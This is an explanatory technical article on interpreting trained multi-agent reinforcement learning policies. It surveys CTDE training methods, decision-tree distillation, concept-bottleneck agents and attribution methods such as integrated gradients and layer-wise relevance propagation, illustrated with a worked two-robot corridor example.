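# Direct interpretability of trained multi-agent reinforcement learning policies

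## How agents trained together work, and what a direct explanation is

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents by trial and error in a shared environment, where the outcome for each agent depends on what the others do. The agents may be warehouse robots, cars at a junction or units in a strategy game. Each one acts through a policy, a function that turns what the agent observes into an action or into probabilities over actions. In current systems that function is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network's weights to increase reward, but it doesn't produce an explanation of the resulting behavior, such as why a robot waits at one door and drives through another.

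Direct interpretability is the attempt to explain the behaviour of a trained network from its inputs, internal values, gradients and weights, without changing its design or replacing it with a simpler model. Most of the methods come from work on image classifiers and language models, and their use on teams of agents is recent. What they can explain depends on what training produces, because some of the networks used in training play no part in the agents' behaviour afterwards.

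### The parts of a multi-agent system

*Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) uses the following notation for N agents, numbered i = 1 to N. At each time step, agent i receives an observation o_i, perhaps with messages c_i from other agents, and produces an action a_i. The environment then changes in response to the joint action a = (a_1, ..., a_N) and returns a reward r. During training, each agent also receives feedback ∇_i, the gradient of a loss, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if each network weight were increased slightly.

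When all agents share one reward, the standard formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes it in full. The environment has a true state s, which no agent sees directly. The state and the agents' joint action a determine the reward R(s, a) and the probabilities of the next state. The team aims to maximise the expected sum of rewards over time, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

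Since one observation may leave out something important, an agent can do better by using its history τ_i, the sequence of its own past observations and actions. Its policy is then π_i(a_i | τ_i), the probability of each action given that history. For the team as a whole,

π(a | τ) = π_1(a_1 | τ_1) × ... × π_N(a_N | τ_N).

Because of the product form, each agent samples its action independently of the others once the histories are fixed. The agents can therefore coordinate only through what they have already observed and the weights they learned in training.

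A policy that uses only the latest observation is reactive. Amato warns that reactive policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory, although they do well when earlier observations add little useful information. Most deep MARL systems get their memory from a recurrent network, which carries a vector of numbers from one step to the next as a compressed record of the history.

### How the agents learn

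The simplest scheme is to let every agent learn alone. In independent Q-learning, agent i keeps an estimate Q_i(τ_i, a_i) of the future reward that follows an action. After each step it moves the estimate a little towards r + γ max Q_i(τ_i′, a_i′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Each agent treats the others as part of its environment. If their policies stayed fixed, this would be an ordinary single-agent problem, but they are learning too, so each agent's environment keeps changing. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, point out that the method therefore isn't guaranteed to converge, even with unlimited exploration, but is still a surprisingly strong baseline.

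At the other extreme, a single controller can choose every agent's action. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, and the controller needs all the agents' observations at every step.

Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) sits between the two, and it is the most common arrangement. During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm may use anything available: the true state, all the histories, all the actions. Afterwards each agent acts on its own history alone. One family of CTDE methods pairs each policy with a critic, a network that estimates future reward from the information of the whole team. In the basic version, the gradient for agent i's policy is the average of

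Q(τ, a) × ∇ log π_i(a_i | τ_i).

The critic's value Q depends on every agent's history and actions, while the policy term contains only agent i's own. An update therefore raises an action's probability most where the critic rated the whole team's situation highly, and that rating can reflect features agent i could not see. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that developers remove or ignore the critic at execution.

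MAPPO, short for multi-agent proximal policy optimisation, is the most widely used method of this kind. It adds a limit on how far one update can shift the probability of an action. In a variant called IPPO, each agent's critic sees only that agent's local history. Amato reports that the two typically perform about equally well on the standard benchmarks.

A critic can also be a poor guide to what an agent had reason to do. Amato's example is a problem called Dec-Tiger, in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and the agents can listen for noisy hints before they open one. A critic that sees only the true state has just two values, one for each position of the tiger. It gives the same value to an agent that has heard ten hints from the left and an agent that has heard none, even though the first is much better placed. Its values therefore show no benefit from listening and can't explain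 why the agents keep doing it.

Another family of CTDE methods does without a separate critic and mixes the agents' own values. Value decomposition networks (VDN) add them up: Q_tot = Q_1 + ... + Q_N. Training fits the total to the team's reward, and each agent then picks the action with the highest Q_i. QMIX, the method of Rashid and colleagues, replaces the sum with a small mixing network under one constraint,

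∂Q_tot / ∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent i.

QMIX keeps its mixing weights at zero or above, so raising one agent's value can never lower the total, Q_tot. When each agent picks its own best action, the team therefore also picks the joint action with the highest Q_tot. Separate networks called hypernetworks generate the weights from the true state, so the same agent can count for more in one situation than in another. After training, the agents act using their own networks, without the mixer.

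Because of this constraint, QMIX cannot exactly represent a task in which an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same time step, as Rashid and colleagues note. For example, two robots stand at opposite ends of an empty corridor, and the team earns 1 if one enters while the other waits, 0 if both wait and −1 if both enter. If robot A's own value is higher for entering than for waiting, the total must be at least as high when A enters, whatever B does. But when B enters, the true value is −1 if A enters and 1 if A waits. If A's own value is higher for waiting, the total must be at least as high when A waits. But when B waits, the true value is 0 if A waits and 1 if A enters. If A's own values are tied, the total cannot differ between its two actions, though the true values do. QMIX can still approximate the values in such tasks, and more closely than VDN can.

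Training fits only the combined value, so Q_i need not equal any expected reward. It is a score that ranks agent i's actions. If Q_i is 4 for entering and 3 for waiting, entering ranks higher, but the 4 should not be reported as a predicted reward.

Parameter sharing can be used with any of these schemes. The agents use copies of one network, which is trained on data from all of them. They can still act differently because their histories differ. In *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the longer account of QMIX, the network also receives an agent ID with each observation, so that one set of weights can hold several policies. Poupart and colleagues suggest that shared weights can count as a form of communication. Sharing makes explanation easier in that there is only one network to study, but an edit to that network changes every agent,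 and a finding about a unit under one agent's ID may not hold under another's.

Training can connect agents even more tightly when they send explicit messages. In DIAL (differentiable inter-agent learning), messages are continuous numbers during training, and gradients flow back through them from the receiver's network into the sender's. At execution, the messages become discrete symbols. They mean whatever helped the two networks earn reward together, which need not match any human vocabulary.

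### What counts as a direct explanation

Poupart and colleagues define direct methods as post hoc methods that apply to a model after training and generate explanations from the network itself. The last requirement excludes fitting a decision tree to imitate the policy and then reading the tree. The post hoc requirement excludes models that are interpretable by design, such as the framework Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) present in *Escaping Local Views*. In that framework, each agent passes its history through a small set of learned concepts and computes its action values from those concepts alone, so the readable layer is there from the start of training.

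An investigator's methods depend on the access the developers provide. With the weights, an investigator can run the policy on any chosen observation and record its activations, the values that each unit takes for that input. They can also run a backward pass, which traces an output to the inputs and units that contributed to it. Causal experiments require slightly more access, because the investigator has to overwrite an activation mid-run and let the rest of the computation continue. All of these methods use a frozen policy, one whose weights no longer change.

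Other questions require rollouts, which are recorded runs of the agents in their environment. Rollouts show which situations occur in practice, and a simulator can generate more of them. Some explanations use only rollouts. For example, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) extracts the order in which each agent completed its tasks from recorded trajectories, merges these orders into one diagram and answers questions such as "When do agents 2 and 4 do task C?" This kind of explanation is post hoc and does not change the policy, but it describes the team's behavior and cannot identify the computation that produced it.

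The critic or mixing network is useful for questions about credit and training. However, it may be missing because deployed agents do not need it, and an explanation drawn from it describes a network that played no part in choosing the action.

### A worked example: two robots and a corridor

A toy policy, invented for illustration, is small enough to check by hand and will serve for several methods. Two robots share a narrow corridor. Robot A stands at one end and must either enter or wait. It observes three things, each 0 or 1:

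- g: its goal is ahead, through the corridor
- t: a teammate is inside the corridor
- c: a warning lamp is on (the plain letter c is the lamp; c_i with a subscript remains a message)

The policy is reactive and has three hidden units. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

- h1 = ReLU(2g − t)
- h2 = ReLU(t + 2c)
- h3 = ReLU(t)

The network combines them into one score for entering rather than waiting,

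y = h1 − 2 × h2 + 0 × h3,

and the robot enters if y is positive.

When the corridor is free and the goal is ahead, g = 1, t = 0 and c = 0. Then h1 = ReLU(2 − 0) = 2, while h2 and h3 are both 0. The score is y = 2 − 0 + 0 = 2, so robot A enters. When the goal is still ahead but a teammate is inside and the lamp is on, g = 1, t = 1 and c = 1. Then h1 = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1, h2 = ReLU(1 + 2) = 3 and h3 = 1. The score is y = 1 − 6 + 0 = −5, so robot A waits.

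| Situation | g, t, c | h1, h2, h3 | y | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor free | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 2 | enter |
| Teammate inside, lamp on | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 3, 1 | −5 | wait |

The unit h3 matches t exactly, so anyone can tell from its value whether a teammate is inside. But its outgoing weight is 0, so it never affects the score.

In training, the lamp was on exactly when a teammate was inside. Robot A therefore met only the four of the eight possible observations in which t and c agree, and reward alone could not distinguish the lamp from the teammate.

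### Why several agents are harder to explain

We can use the weights to trace robot A's decision to wait to a large value of h2, but much of what people want to know about a team is not part of that calculation.

Partial observation is one reason these policies are hard to explain. Robot A is unusually easy to understand because its action depends only on its current input. A recurrent policy acts on its history, and with five possible observations per step, there are nearly ten million possible observation histories of length ten. The network compresses them into one vector, and Sun and colleagues write that such vectors give little insight into the information behind an individual decision. An outside observer who sees the whole map can also err by explaining an action with facts the agent never had.

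The agents also respond to one another. Robot A waits because t = 1, but t = 1 because robot B went in, and the reason for that is in B's network. If B's developers retrained it to drive more slowly, A would wait more often even though its own weights hadn't changed. Similarly, if an experimenter forces A to enter once, B observes something different on the next step, acts differently and changes what A sees. Feature-importance methods score the inputs behind one action at one time step, and *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (2026) lists among their limits in MARL that they struggle to capture behaviour that unfolds over many steps.

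Some behaviour arises only when policies run together. Suppose that robot B stands at the far end of the free corridor and runs a copy of A's policy. Each robot observes g = 1, t = 0, c = 0 and computes y = 2, so both enter and meet in the middle. The forward pass correctly explains why each robot entered, but no unit in either network represents the resulting jam.

Successful coordination can be just as hard to locate. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) observe in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* that agents trained together typically settle on conventions that are efficient, arbitrary and brittle with unfamiliar partners. A rule such as "the robot from the north goes first" works only because both policies fit it, so neither policy's part makes much sense alone. Boggess and colleagues stress that the global order of tasks is also difficult to infer from raw trajectories,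 because each policy governs only local behaviour, possibly without information about what the other agents are doing. When the trajectories leave open whether task B came before task C, the explanation their method produces is only that B "may" need to come first.

Single-agent tools still apply to each member of a team separately, and Poupart and colleagues recommend this approach for questions about one agent's biases or decisions. To study roles, communication and coordination, they propose extensions that compare or connect several networks. Their paper is a call to action without experiments, and they describe its research directions as speculative.

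## Explaining trained agents as they are, or building readable ones

Poupart and colleagues argued for direct interpretability in a paper published in February 2025, when most research on explaining reinforcement-learning agents aimed to produce models simple enough for a person to read. Developers can get such a model by distillation, which fits a simpler model to a trained network, or by designing the network itself to be interpretable. Poupart and colleagues doubt that either approach will scale to large networks and many agents.

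### The case for leaving the network alone

They argue mainly that a direct method needs no retraining, so it works on an existing system that nobody wants to rebuild. They add that rigid, readable designs often lower performance and fail to capture emergent behaviour, and that distillation takes a lot of computation and scales poorly when one simple model has to cover a whole complex policy. They support these points with citations, not experiments, and don't measure how much performance a readable design loses or how much computation a direct method saves.

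In the rest of their proposal, they speculate about problems that direct methods might help with, and sort them into problems with single agents, the group and the training process.

| Level | Problem | Proposed approach |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Finding learned biases | Score the inputs behind many decisions and cluster the results |
| | Compressing a policy | Prune the weights that contribute little |
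| | Decomposing a decision | Extract the part of the network that carries it out |
| | Editing a policy | Change the internal values or weights behind an unwanted association |
| Group | Identifying teams | Group agents by their weights in the mixing network, or by features found in their activations |
| | Measuring contributions | Propagate relevance back to each agent, as a cheaper substitute for Shapley values |
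| | Monitoring messages in ordinary language | Find the words that most affected a prediction |
| | Decoding learned messages | Align the agents' internal representations and intervene on them |
| | Coordinating swarms | Steer activations towards cooperation or a better spread of goals |
| Training | Analysing states | Decode the internal states of a learned model of the environment |
| | Decomposing rewards | Trace the reward's influence to concepts inside the network |
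| | Choosing training samples | Prefer experiences that importance scores mark as critical |
| | Following learning | Test each agent for chosen concepts as training proceeds |
| | Sharing experience | Cluster experiences by the agents' internal representations |

The rows differ in how much earlier work supports them. Researchers had already computed Shapley values, which average an agent's added value over all orders of assembling the team, for multi-agent systems. Others had used internal representations to decide which agents should share parameters. The precedents for steering and for tracking what a network learns come from single agents and game-playing networks such as AlphaZero. Teams identified from the mixing network may not match the agents' behaviour, because agents act without that network after training.

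### Turning a network into a decision tree

A decision tree chooses an action through a series of tests, such as "is a teammate inside the corridor?" A person can follow the path that led to an action, and a computer can check all the paths. This makes distillation attractive for safety, because a developer may be able to prove properties of the tree that nobody could prove of the network.

VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), trains the tree by imitation. The algorithm runs a policy, collects the states it reaches and labels each one with the action the network would take there. It fits a tree to the labelled states, lets the tree act, labels the new states and fits again. It repeats these steps because a slightly wrong tree reaches states the network never visited, and the tree needs correct labels there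 too.

Some mistakes also cost more than others. VIPER samples states for the tree in proportion to

w(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a),

the gap between the best and worst action according to the network's value estimates. If waiting is worth 5 and entering 4.9, the weight is 0.1. If waiting is worth 5 and entering −5, the weight is 10, and the tree is much more likely to spend one of its few branches on getting that state right.

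Bastani and colleagues extracted a decision tree that provably never loses a toy version of Pong, and another that provably keeps a pole balanced on a cart. They also proved a robustness property for a tree that plays a variant of Atari Pong. All three performed as well as the original networks. But these are small single-agent tasks, and the Atari tree received symbolic features of the game instead of pixels.

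In *MAVIPER*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) extended the method to teams. Their simpler version, IVIPER, distils each agent separately, while MAVIPER grows the trees together. As it builds one agent's tree, MAVIPER uses the other agents' anticipated trees to predict what they will do, and it concentrates on states critical for the interaction. In three simple simulated environments, both versions generally beat the baselines, and MAVIPER's agents coordinated better than IVIPER's. This is good evidence for distilling a team jointly, but beating other tree-building methods does not show that the trees match the networks they came from.

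A tree can also reproduce every recorded action and still misdescribe the network. In the corridor example, the lamp was on in training exactly when a teammate was inside. One tree might make robot A enter if its goal is ahead and no teammate is inside. Another might make A enter if its goal is ahead and the lamp is off. Both match the network's actions on all four observations that A encountered in training.

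The trees disagree with the network in some situations that were not recorded. If the goal is ahead, the corridor is empty and the lamp is on, the network's score is y = 2 − 2 × 2 = −2 and the robot waits, but the first tree would make it enter. If a teammate is inside and the lamp is off, the score is y = 1 − 2 × 1 = −1 and the robot again waits, but the second tree would make it enter. A tree describes the deployed policy exactly if the developer deploys the tree itself, but if the developer keeps the network, the tree is a summary that may fail outside the recorded situations.

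### Making agents predict named concepts

Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, took the other route and built the readable part into the network. His concept bottleneck policies split each agent's decision into two steps:

ĉ_i = f_i(o_i), then a_i ~ π_i^act(a_i | ĉ_i).

The network first estimates a list of named concepts, ĉ_i, from the observation. It then chooses the action from those estimates alone. In a cooking game the concepts include each agent's position and orientation, whether it holds a tomato, a dish or soup, and how far the pot has cooked. The simulator supplies the correct values during training, and the loss is

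L = L_RL + λ L_C,

where L_RL is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, L_C measures errors in the concepts and λ sets how much those errors count.

The named layer makes experiments easy. Grupen overwrote one or more concept estimates with a fixed value, let the agents continue and measured how much reward they lost. He trained ten sets of policies in a kitchen with duplicate ingredients and tools, where agents could succeed together or separately. He tested each set over 100 trajectories for each of five random seeds.

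In one pair, an agent carried tomatoes to the pot while its partner handled the dishes, and reward collapsed when Grupen overwrote each agent's estimates about the other. In another pair, the agents worked on opposite sides of the kitchen, and the same intervention did not lower reward. In a kitchen with a barrier that forced the agents to pass items across, the intervention brought reward close to zero for every policy.

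When Grupen overwrote the teammate concepts one at a time, reward fell only for the teammate's orientation. The fixed value might have confused the network, so he also tried orientation estimates that the network had produced in normal play, and reward still dropped. When he retrained agents without orientation among the concepts, they relied mainly on whether the teammate was holding soup. Grupen takes this as a sign of brittle conventions, since the agents coordinated through one cue when several were available.

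He used the same method to look for lazy agents, which contribute little to the team's reward, but this time he overwrote each agent's estimates about itself. The team lost a lot of reward when both agents were working, a little when only one was productive but the two shared a workspace, and none when one agent never moved.

A competitive capture-the-flag game provided a further check. One red agent's results depended on concepts about itself, its home flag and the blue attacker, while its partner's results depended on both flags and all the other agents. Grupen inferred that the first agent was defending and its partner was attacking, which matched recordings of the game.

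These tests detect whether agents use current information about themselves and their teammates, so they can miss coordination that relies on fixed rules. For example, two robots might avoid a collision by following the rule that the one from the north goes first, without either having to watch the other. Overwriting their estimates about each other may then change nothing. Grupen therefore limits his claim to explicit coordination, where agents directly use signals from each other.

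The method also needs concepts chosen by a person and labeled by a simulator. A network can hide extra information in its concept estimates, for example by shifting a position slightly. Grupen tested for this in another game by replacing all the estimates with the true values. Reward fell only slightly, so the estimates probably contained some hidden information, but the agents did not depend on much of it.

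### Learning the concepts without labels

Labels are a bottleneck in large systems. ELV, a framework by Sun and colleagues, learns its concepts without them. However, it changes the architecture by replacing the network that computes each agent's individual value, while keeping the existing mixer, such as QMIX.

By default each agent has 16 concept slots. For every slot the network produces one vector for "present" and one for "absent", and blends them according to an estimated probability p. It then computes

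Q_i = W × Σ_k (α_k + β_k) c_k + b,

where c_k is the blended vector for slot k. The weight α_k reflects the slot's relevance to the team's overall situation, and β_k reflects its interaction with teammates' concepts. Extra training objectives push the concepts to retain enough information to reconstruct the agent's observation and, when the team's concepts are combined, the global state.

This process does not name the slots, so Sun and colleagues name them after training. They measure how strongly each slot affects the reconstruction of each observation feature, then match each feature to exactly one slot, even if several slots carry information about it. The measurement is gradient attribution, a direct interpretability method applied to a model that is supposed to be readable already.

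Sun and colleagues tested the names on a StarCraft map where three allied units fight five enemies. The unmodified agents won all ten games. They won none when Sun and colleagues fixed p at 0 in either the slot for the third enemy or the slot for the agent's own state. The two teammate slots mattered much less, and the agents still won eight or nine games whether p was fixed at 0 or at 1. With only ten games per setting, small differences mean little, but the gap between the enemy slot and the teammate slots is unlikely to be due to chance.

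That result makes some of their other evidence look weaker. They report that one agent's "dependency" on a distant teammate rose from a roughly even split between its two teammates to 0.541 during an attack, and interpret this as coordination. But the number is a normalised interaction score inside the network, and they did not intervene on it, so they haven't shown that the teammate changed the agent's action.

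### What readability costs

These experiments give limited support to Poupart and colleagues' claim that readable designs often compromise performance. Grupen's agents matched ordinary PPO agents in every environment he tried when λ was 0.5 or less. Their reward fell when λ exceeded 0.75. When λ was 5 or more, it fell to zero in all but the simplest environment, because training then weighted concept accuracy far more heavily than the task.

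But his PPO agents had the same architecture, including the narrow layer, and lacked only the concept loss. The comparison shows that training this layer to represent named concepts lowers performance only slightly, but not how either version would compare with a network that has no narrow layer.

Sun and colleagues report better results than QMIX on several hard StarCraft maps, averaged over five training runs. On two maps where VDN alone almost never won, adding ELV produced high win rates. So a concept layer doesn't have to make agents perform worse.

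It is harder to say how much of the improvement comes from the concepts. ELV also rewards agents for reaching situations where it predicts the next concepts poorly, which encourages exploration. When Sun and colleagues removed this bonus, performance dropped sharply on a map where the full system won over 90% of its games. According to the equations, ELV also computes an agent's weights from the whole team's concepts, even after training. A QMIX agent acts only on its own history, so ELV may be receiving information that QMIX lacks.

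The number of concepts also affects performance. With 8 concept slots, performance fell sharply on one of the harder maps, while 24 slots helped most in complex battles and made little difference in small ones. A person would find 8 concepts easier to follow than 24, so here greater readability did reduce performance.

### Predicting what the agents will do

An explanation should help someone predict an agent's behaviour in a new situation. A deployed decision tree does this perfectly if it is small enough to read. Concept policies do this less well because only part of the policy is readable. Grupen's agents expose their estimates of concepts such as a teammate's orientation, but a further two-layer neural network turns those estimates into an action. A person who knows every concept value may still not know which way the agent will move, and Grupen needed interventions to find out which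 concepts mattered.

There is less reason to expect direct explanations to predict an agent's behavior. Poupart and colleagues concede that these methods often produce metrics with "limited predictive power" and say researchers should keep their claims reasonable. They cite known failures of saliency maps, which highlight the inputs that seem to matter, and of counterfactual explanations. Because there is no known correct explanation to compare against, they call for better evaluation, including tests outside the training distribution.

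The corridor policy has this problem. When the corridor is free and the goal is ahead, the gradient of y is 2 for the goal, −1 for the teammate and 0 for the lamp. The lamp's gradient is 0 because h2 is exactly at the bend of the ReLU, where standard software sets the slope to 0. Switching the lamp on lowers y from 2 to −2 and stops the robot, but anyone relying on the gradient would expect it to make no difference.

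The tree that tests for a teammate makes the same mistake, because it also ignores the lamp. An investigator with the weights can avoid both errors by running the network on the new observation, which gives its exact action. This is an advantage of keeping the original network, but it only works for observations that somebody thinks to try. Neither Grupen nor Sun and colleagues tested how well people could predict actions from concepts, so we still don't know how concepts compare with direct explanations for trained teams.

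### Software for models with several networks

Running that comparison requires software that can handle a whole team of agents. Many interpretability tools suit a single network with one input and one output, while a MARL system may have a separate policy and critic for every agent. *TDHook* (Poupart, 2025) describes an open-source library for such cases. The library works with any PyTorch model and stores inputs, outputs, activations and gradients in labelled collections. It has more than 25 methods, including relevance propagation, linear probes and steering. Before running the model, a user can also specify which internal values to record or replace.

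In Poupart's benchmark, TDHook ran one attribution method up to twice as fast as Captum, a widely used library, when the model had several outputs to explain. Speed matters because some direct methods need a lot of compute. Activation patching, which replaces internal values to see whether the output changes, needs a separate forward pass for each component tested. An approximation needs only two forward passes and one backward pass in total, but in his tests on the language model GPT-2, only its variants closely related to the gradient tracked the full method well.

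Poupart's reinforcement-learning examples are much smaller than a MARL team. One uses a chess network with separate outputs for the next move and the chance of winning. He computed saliency maps for both outputs on a single position with a forced checkmate. The rook and bishop that deliver the mate supported the best move, while the enemy queen, which a knight could capture, supported the prediction of a win. He notes that the maps have limited predictive power but can give basic insights. Although chess has two players, he analyzed only one network.

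The other example is a single PPO agent balancing a double pendulum. Poupart trained a linear probe, a simple model that reads a chosen quantity from activations, to predict the agent's action from each layer of its policy and value networks. The policy network held more information about the action, as expected. But probes on some layers of the value network, which does not choose actions, also predicted the action better than a probe trained on the raw observations. Like h3 in the corridor policy, the value network contains information that a probe can read but the decision does not use.

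Neither example involves agents trained together. Poupart notes that decentralised agents may each have their own policy and value network, and that TDHook can wrap the training loss that groups such networks into one module. He demonstrates this only on the pendulum agent.

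## Relevance backpropagation: tracing an action to the agent's inputs

With a teammate inside the corridor and the lamp on, robot A scores −5 and waits. Any of its three inputs could be responsible. Attribution methods score each input's contribution to the output, and the ones described here work backwards through the frozen network. They require access to the network's weights but use only one pass or a few dozen per decision.

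### Gradients and integrated gradients

Gradient saliency scores input p by the slope of the output with respect to it,

S_p = ∂y / ∂x_p.

Robot A's slopes are 2 for the goal, −3 for the teammate and −4 for the lamp. With image inputs, researchers usually draw the saliency map as a heatmap over the pixels. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several uses of such maps on single agents, including maps that score whole objects in Ms. Pac-Man instead of pixels.

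A slope only describes small changes, and in the free corridor it missed the lamp altogether. Integrated gradients use an average slope instead. The investigator picks a baseline input b, moves in a straight line from b to the actual input x, and averages the slopes met on the way:

IG_p = (x_p − b_p) × (average of ∂y/∂x_p between b and x).

These scores always add up to y(x) − y(b), a property called completeness. With all zeros as the baseline, robot A's decision to wait splits into +2 for the goal, −3 for the teammate and −4 for the lamp. With the free corridor as the baseline, the goal gets 0, because it is ahead in both situations, and the other two scores are still −3 and −4. The total is now −7, because y drops from 2 to −5. The choice of baseline therefore determines which change in output the scores explain. Yang, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *Q-value Path Decomposition for Deep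 Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, object that the usual zero baseline and straight-line path don't reflect how an agent's observations change during an episode.

Completeness also doesn't ensure that a method can reliably infer how a model responds to changed inputs. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a method that is both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at this. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each model. The theorems cover integrated gradients and SHAP, which applies Shapley values to input features, and they hold for model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks.

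The corridor policy shows how this can happen. In the free corridor, with a zero baseline, the goal gets a score of +2 and the other inputs get 0. Deleting h2 from the network leaves these scores unchanged, so they can't distinguish the two policies, even though the original robot waits when the lamp comes on and the altered one drives in.

The theorems concern what can happen across a class of models, so they don't show that the scores mislead for any particular trained policy. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs, which is easy with a frozen policy. The theorems don't cover plain gradients, because they are not complete, or layer-wise relevance propagation, because it is not generally linear. But layer-wise relevance propagation also gives scores of +2, 0 and 0 for both of these corridor policies,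 so it doesn't distinguish them either.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output value, called its relevance, and shares it out one layer at a time. Let a_j be the activation of unit j, w_jk the weight from unit j to unit k in the next layer, and R_k the relevance that has already reached unit k. The basic rule is

R_j = Σ_k (a_j w_jk / Σ_j′ a_j′ w_j′k) R_k.

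The fraction is unit j's share of everything that flowed into unit k. The shares for each k add up to 1, so every layer has the same total relevance as the output, which is known as LRP's conservation property.

For robot A, the calculation starts from the score y = −5. The hidden units contributed 1 × 1 = 1, −2 × 3 = −6 and 0 × 1 = 0 to that score, so h1 receives a relevance of (1 / −5) × −5 = +1, h2 receives −6 and h3 receives 0. h1 is the sum of 2g = 2 and −t = −1, so its +1 splits into +2 for the goal and −1 for the teammate. h2 is the sum of t = 1 and 2c = 2, so its −6 splits into −2 for the teammate and −4 for the lamp. In total, the goal gets +2, the teammate −3 and the lamp −4.

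The lamp therefore contributes more than the teammate to the decision to wait. Switching the lamp off raises the score by 4 and removing the teammate raises it by 3, as their relevance suggests, though the robot still waits in both cases. Setting the goal input g to 0 lowers the score by 1, not by the 2 its relevance suggests, because ReLU keeps h1 from falling below 0.

These are also the scores that come from multiplying each input by its gradient, and the match is no accident. Suppose that the relevance of each unit k equals a_k × ∂y/∂a_k. In a ReLU network without bias terms, the sum in the denominator is just a_k whenever the unit is active, so it cancels:

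R_j = Σ_k a_j w_jk × ∂y/∂a_k = a_j × ∂y/∂a_j.

The same form holds for each earlier layer, down to the inputs. Bias terms complicate this because they also contribute to each unit, so the investigator has to decide whether they should absorb some of the relevance.

The basic rule breaks down when the contributions to a unit cancel. In the free corridor nothing flows into h2, and the rule divides 0 by 0. When the sum is close to 0 but not equal to it, the shares become enormous with opposite signs. The stabilised variant adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator:

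R_j = Σ_k (a_j w_jk / (z_k + ε × sign(z_k))) R_k, where z_k = Σ_j′ a_j′ w_j′k

and sign(0) counts as +1. The price is that some relevance disappears at every layer. With ε = 1, far larger than anyone would choose in practice, robot A's inputs receive only −3.33 of the original −5.

Other rules treat supporting and opposing contributions differently. The αβ-rule weights positive contributions by α and negative ones by β, with α − β = 1 to keep the total constant. With α = 1 and β = 0, it ignores negative contributions. If we apply it to the score for waiting, −y = 5, all the relevance goes to h2 and then to the teammate and the lamp. If we apply it to y, the entire −5 goes to h1, the only positive contributor, and then to the goal, so a reader of that map would conclude that the robot waited because of its goal.

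| Method, with teammate inside and lamp on | Goal | Teammate | Lamp | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | +2 | −3 | −4 | −5 |
| Integrated gradients, free-corridor baseline | 0 | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| LRP, basic rule | +2 | −3 | −4 | −5 |
| LRP, stabilised with ε = 1 | +0.83 | −1.67 | −2.5 | −3.33 |
| LRP, positive contributions only, applied to −y | 0 | +1.67 | +3.33 | +5 |
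| LRP, positive contributions only, applied to y | −5 | 0 | 0 | −5 |

### Evidence from agents trained alone

For years, researchers mostly inferred an agent's strategy from a few heatmaps. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) tested this practice on Atari agents in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. In Breakout, for example, saliency around a gap in the bricks had suggested that agents aim for tunnels. When Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks, the saliency didn't reliably follow the tunnel. They used gradient, perturbation and object saliency maps rather than LRP, but LRP users also infer strategies from maps, so the same objection applies. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses, which experiments then have to test.

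Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) included such experiments in their study of how agents learn, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used LRP to select the most relevant units in the last hidden layer, enough to cover 90% of the relevance. They then traced each of these units back to the pixels and added up the relevance that fell on each object, such as the ball or a paddle. The average over 50 labelled inputs is the agent's "attention" to each object, which here means a share of relevance and is unrelated to attention layers. They repeated the measurement on the same 50 inputs throughout training.

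Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on four Atari games. In Breakout, agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn action values from a buffer of stored experience, ended with about 60% of their attention on the bricks. Agents trained with A2C and PPO, which improve a policy from recent experience, ended with about 20%. When they then changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents played as before. Changing the score display and the wall did not measurably affect any of the agents.

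This is good evidence because the maps showed signs of a weakness that was not visible in the scores, and the intervention confirmed it. Buffer size seems to be part of the cause. Larger buffers raised attention to the bricks from about 25% to about 60%, and DQN agents with small buffers performed better with the new colours. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and these runs used only three agents per setting.

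An experiment with a custom version of Pong tested the influence of reward. Both variants added a second ball, but only one rewarded the agent for hitting it. Across 50 agents per variant, the attention profiles separated almost perfectly (R = 0.97, where 1 is complete separation), though agents with the worthless ball still gave it some attention. In 100 trials that forced a choice between the balls, 20 agents per variant mostly went for the ball that got more of their attention, and agents trained with the worthless ball sometimes still went for it. *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024) had earlier found the same link in the same games. The link is a correlation, since the reward could have shaped both attention and choice, and nobody altered the agents' internal use of the second ball to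 see whether their choices changed.

The weakest of the three case studies involved a simulated arm that had to press a button matching a colour on a screen. Agents trained with moving buttons attended more to the buttons than agents trained with fixed ones (p = 0.009), and Beylier and colleagues took this to mean that the fixed-button agents had overfitted to the arm's sensed position. But the moving-button agents scored −4.5 on average, against 76.4 for the others, so this compares agents that largely couldn't do the task with agents that could. Gradient maps showed a difference in the same direction, but the test was inconclusive.

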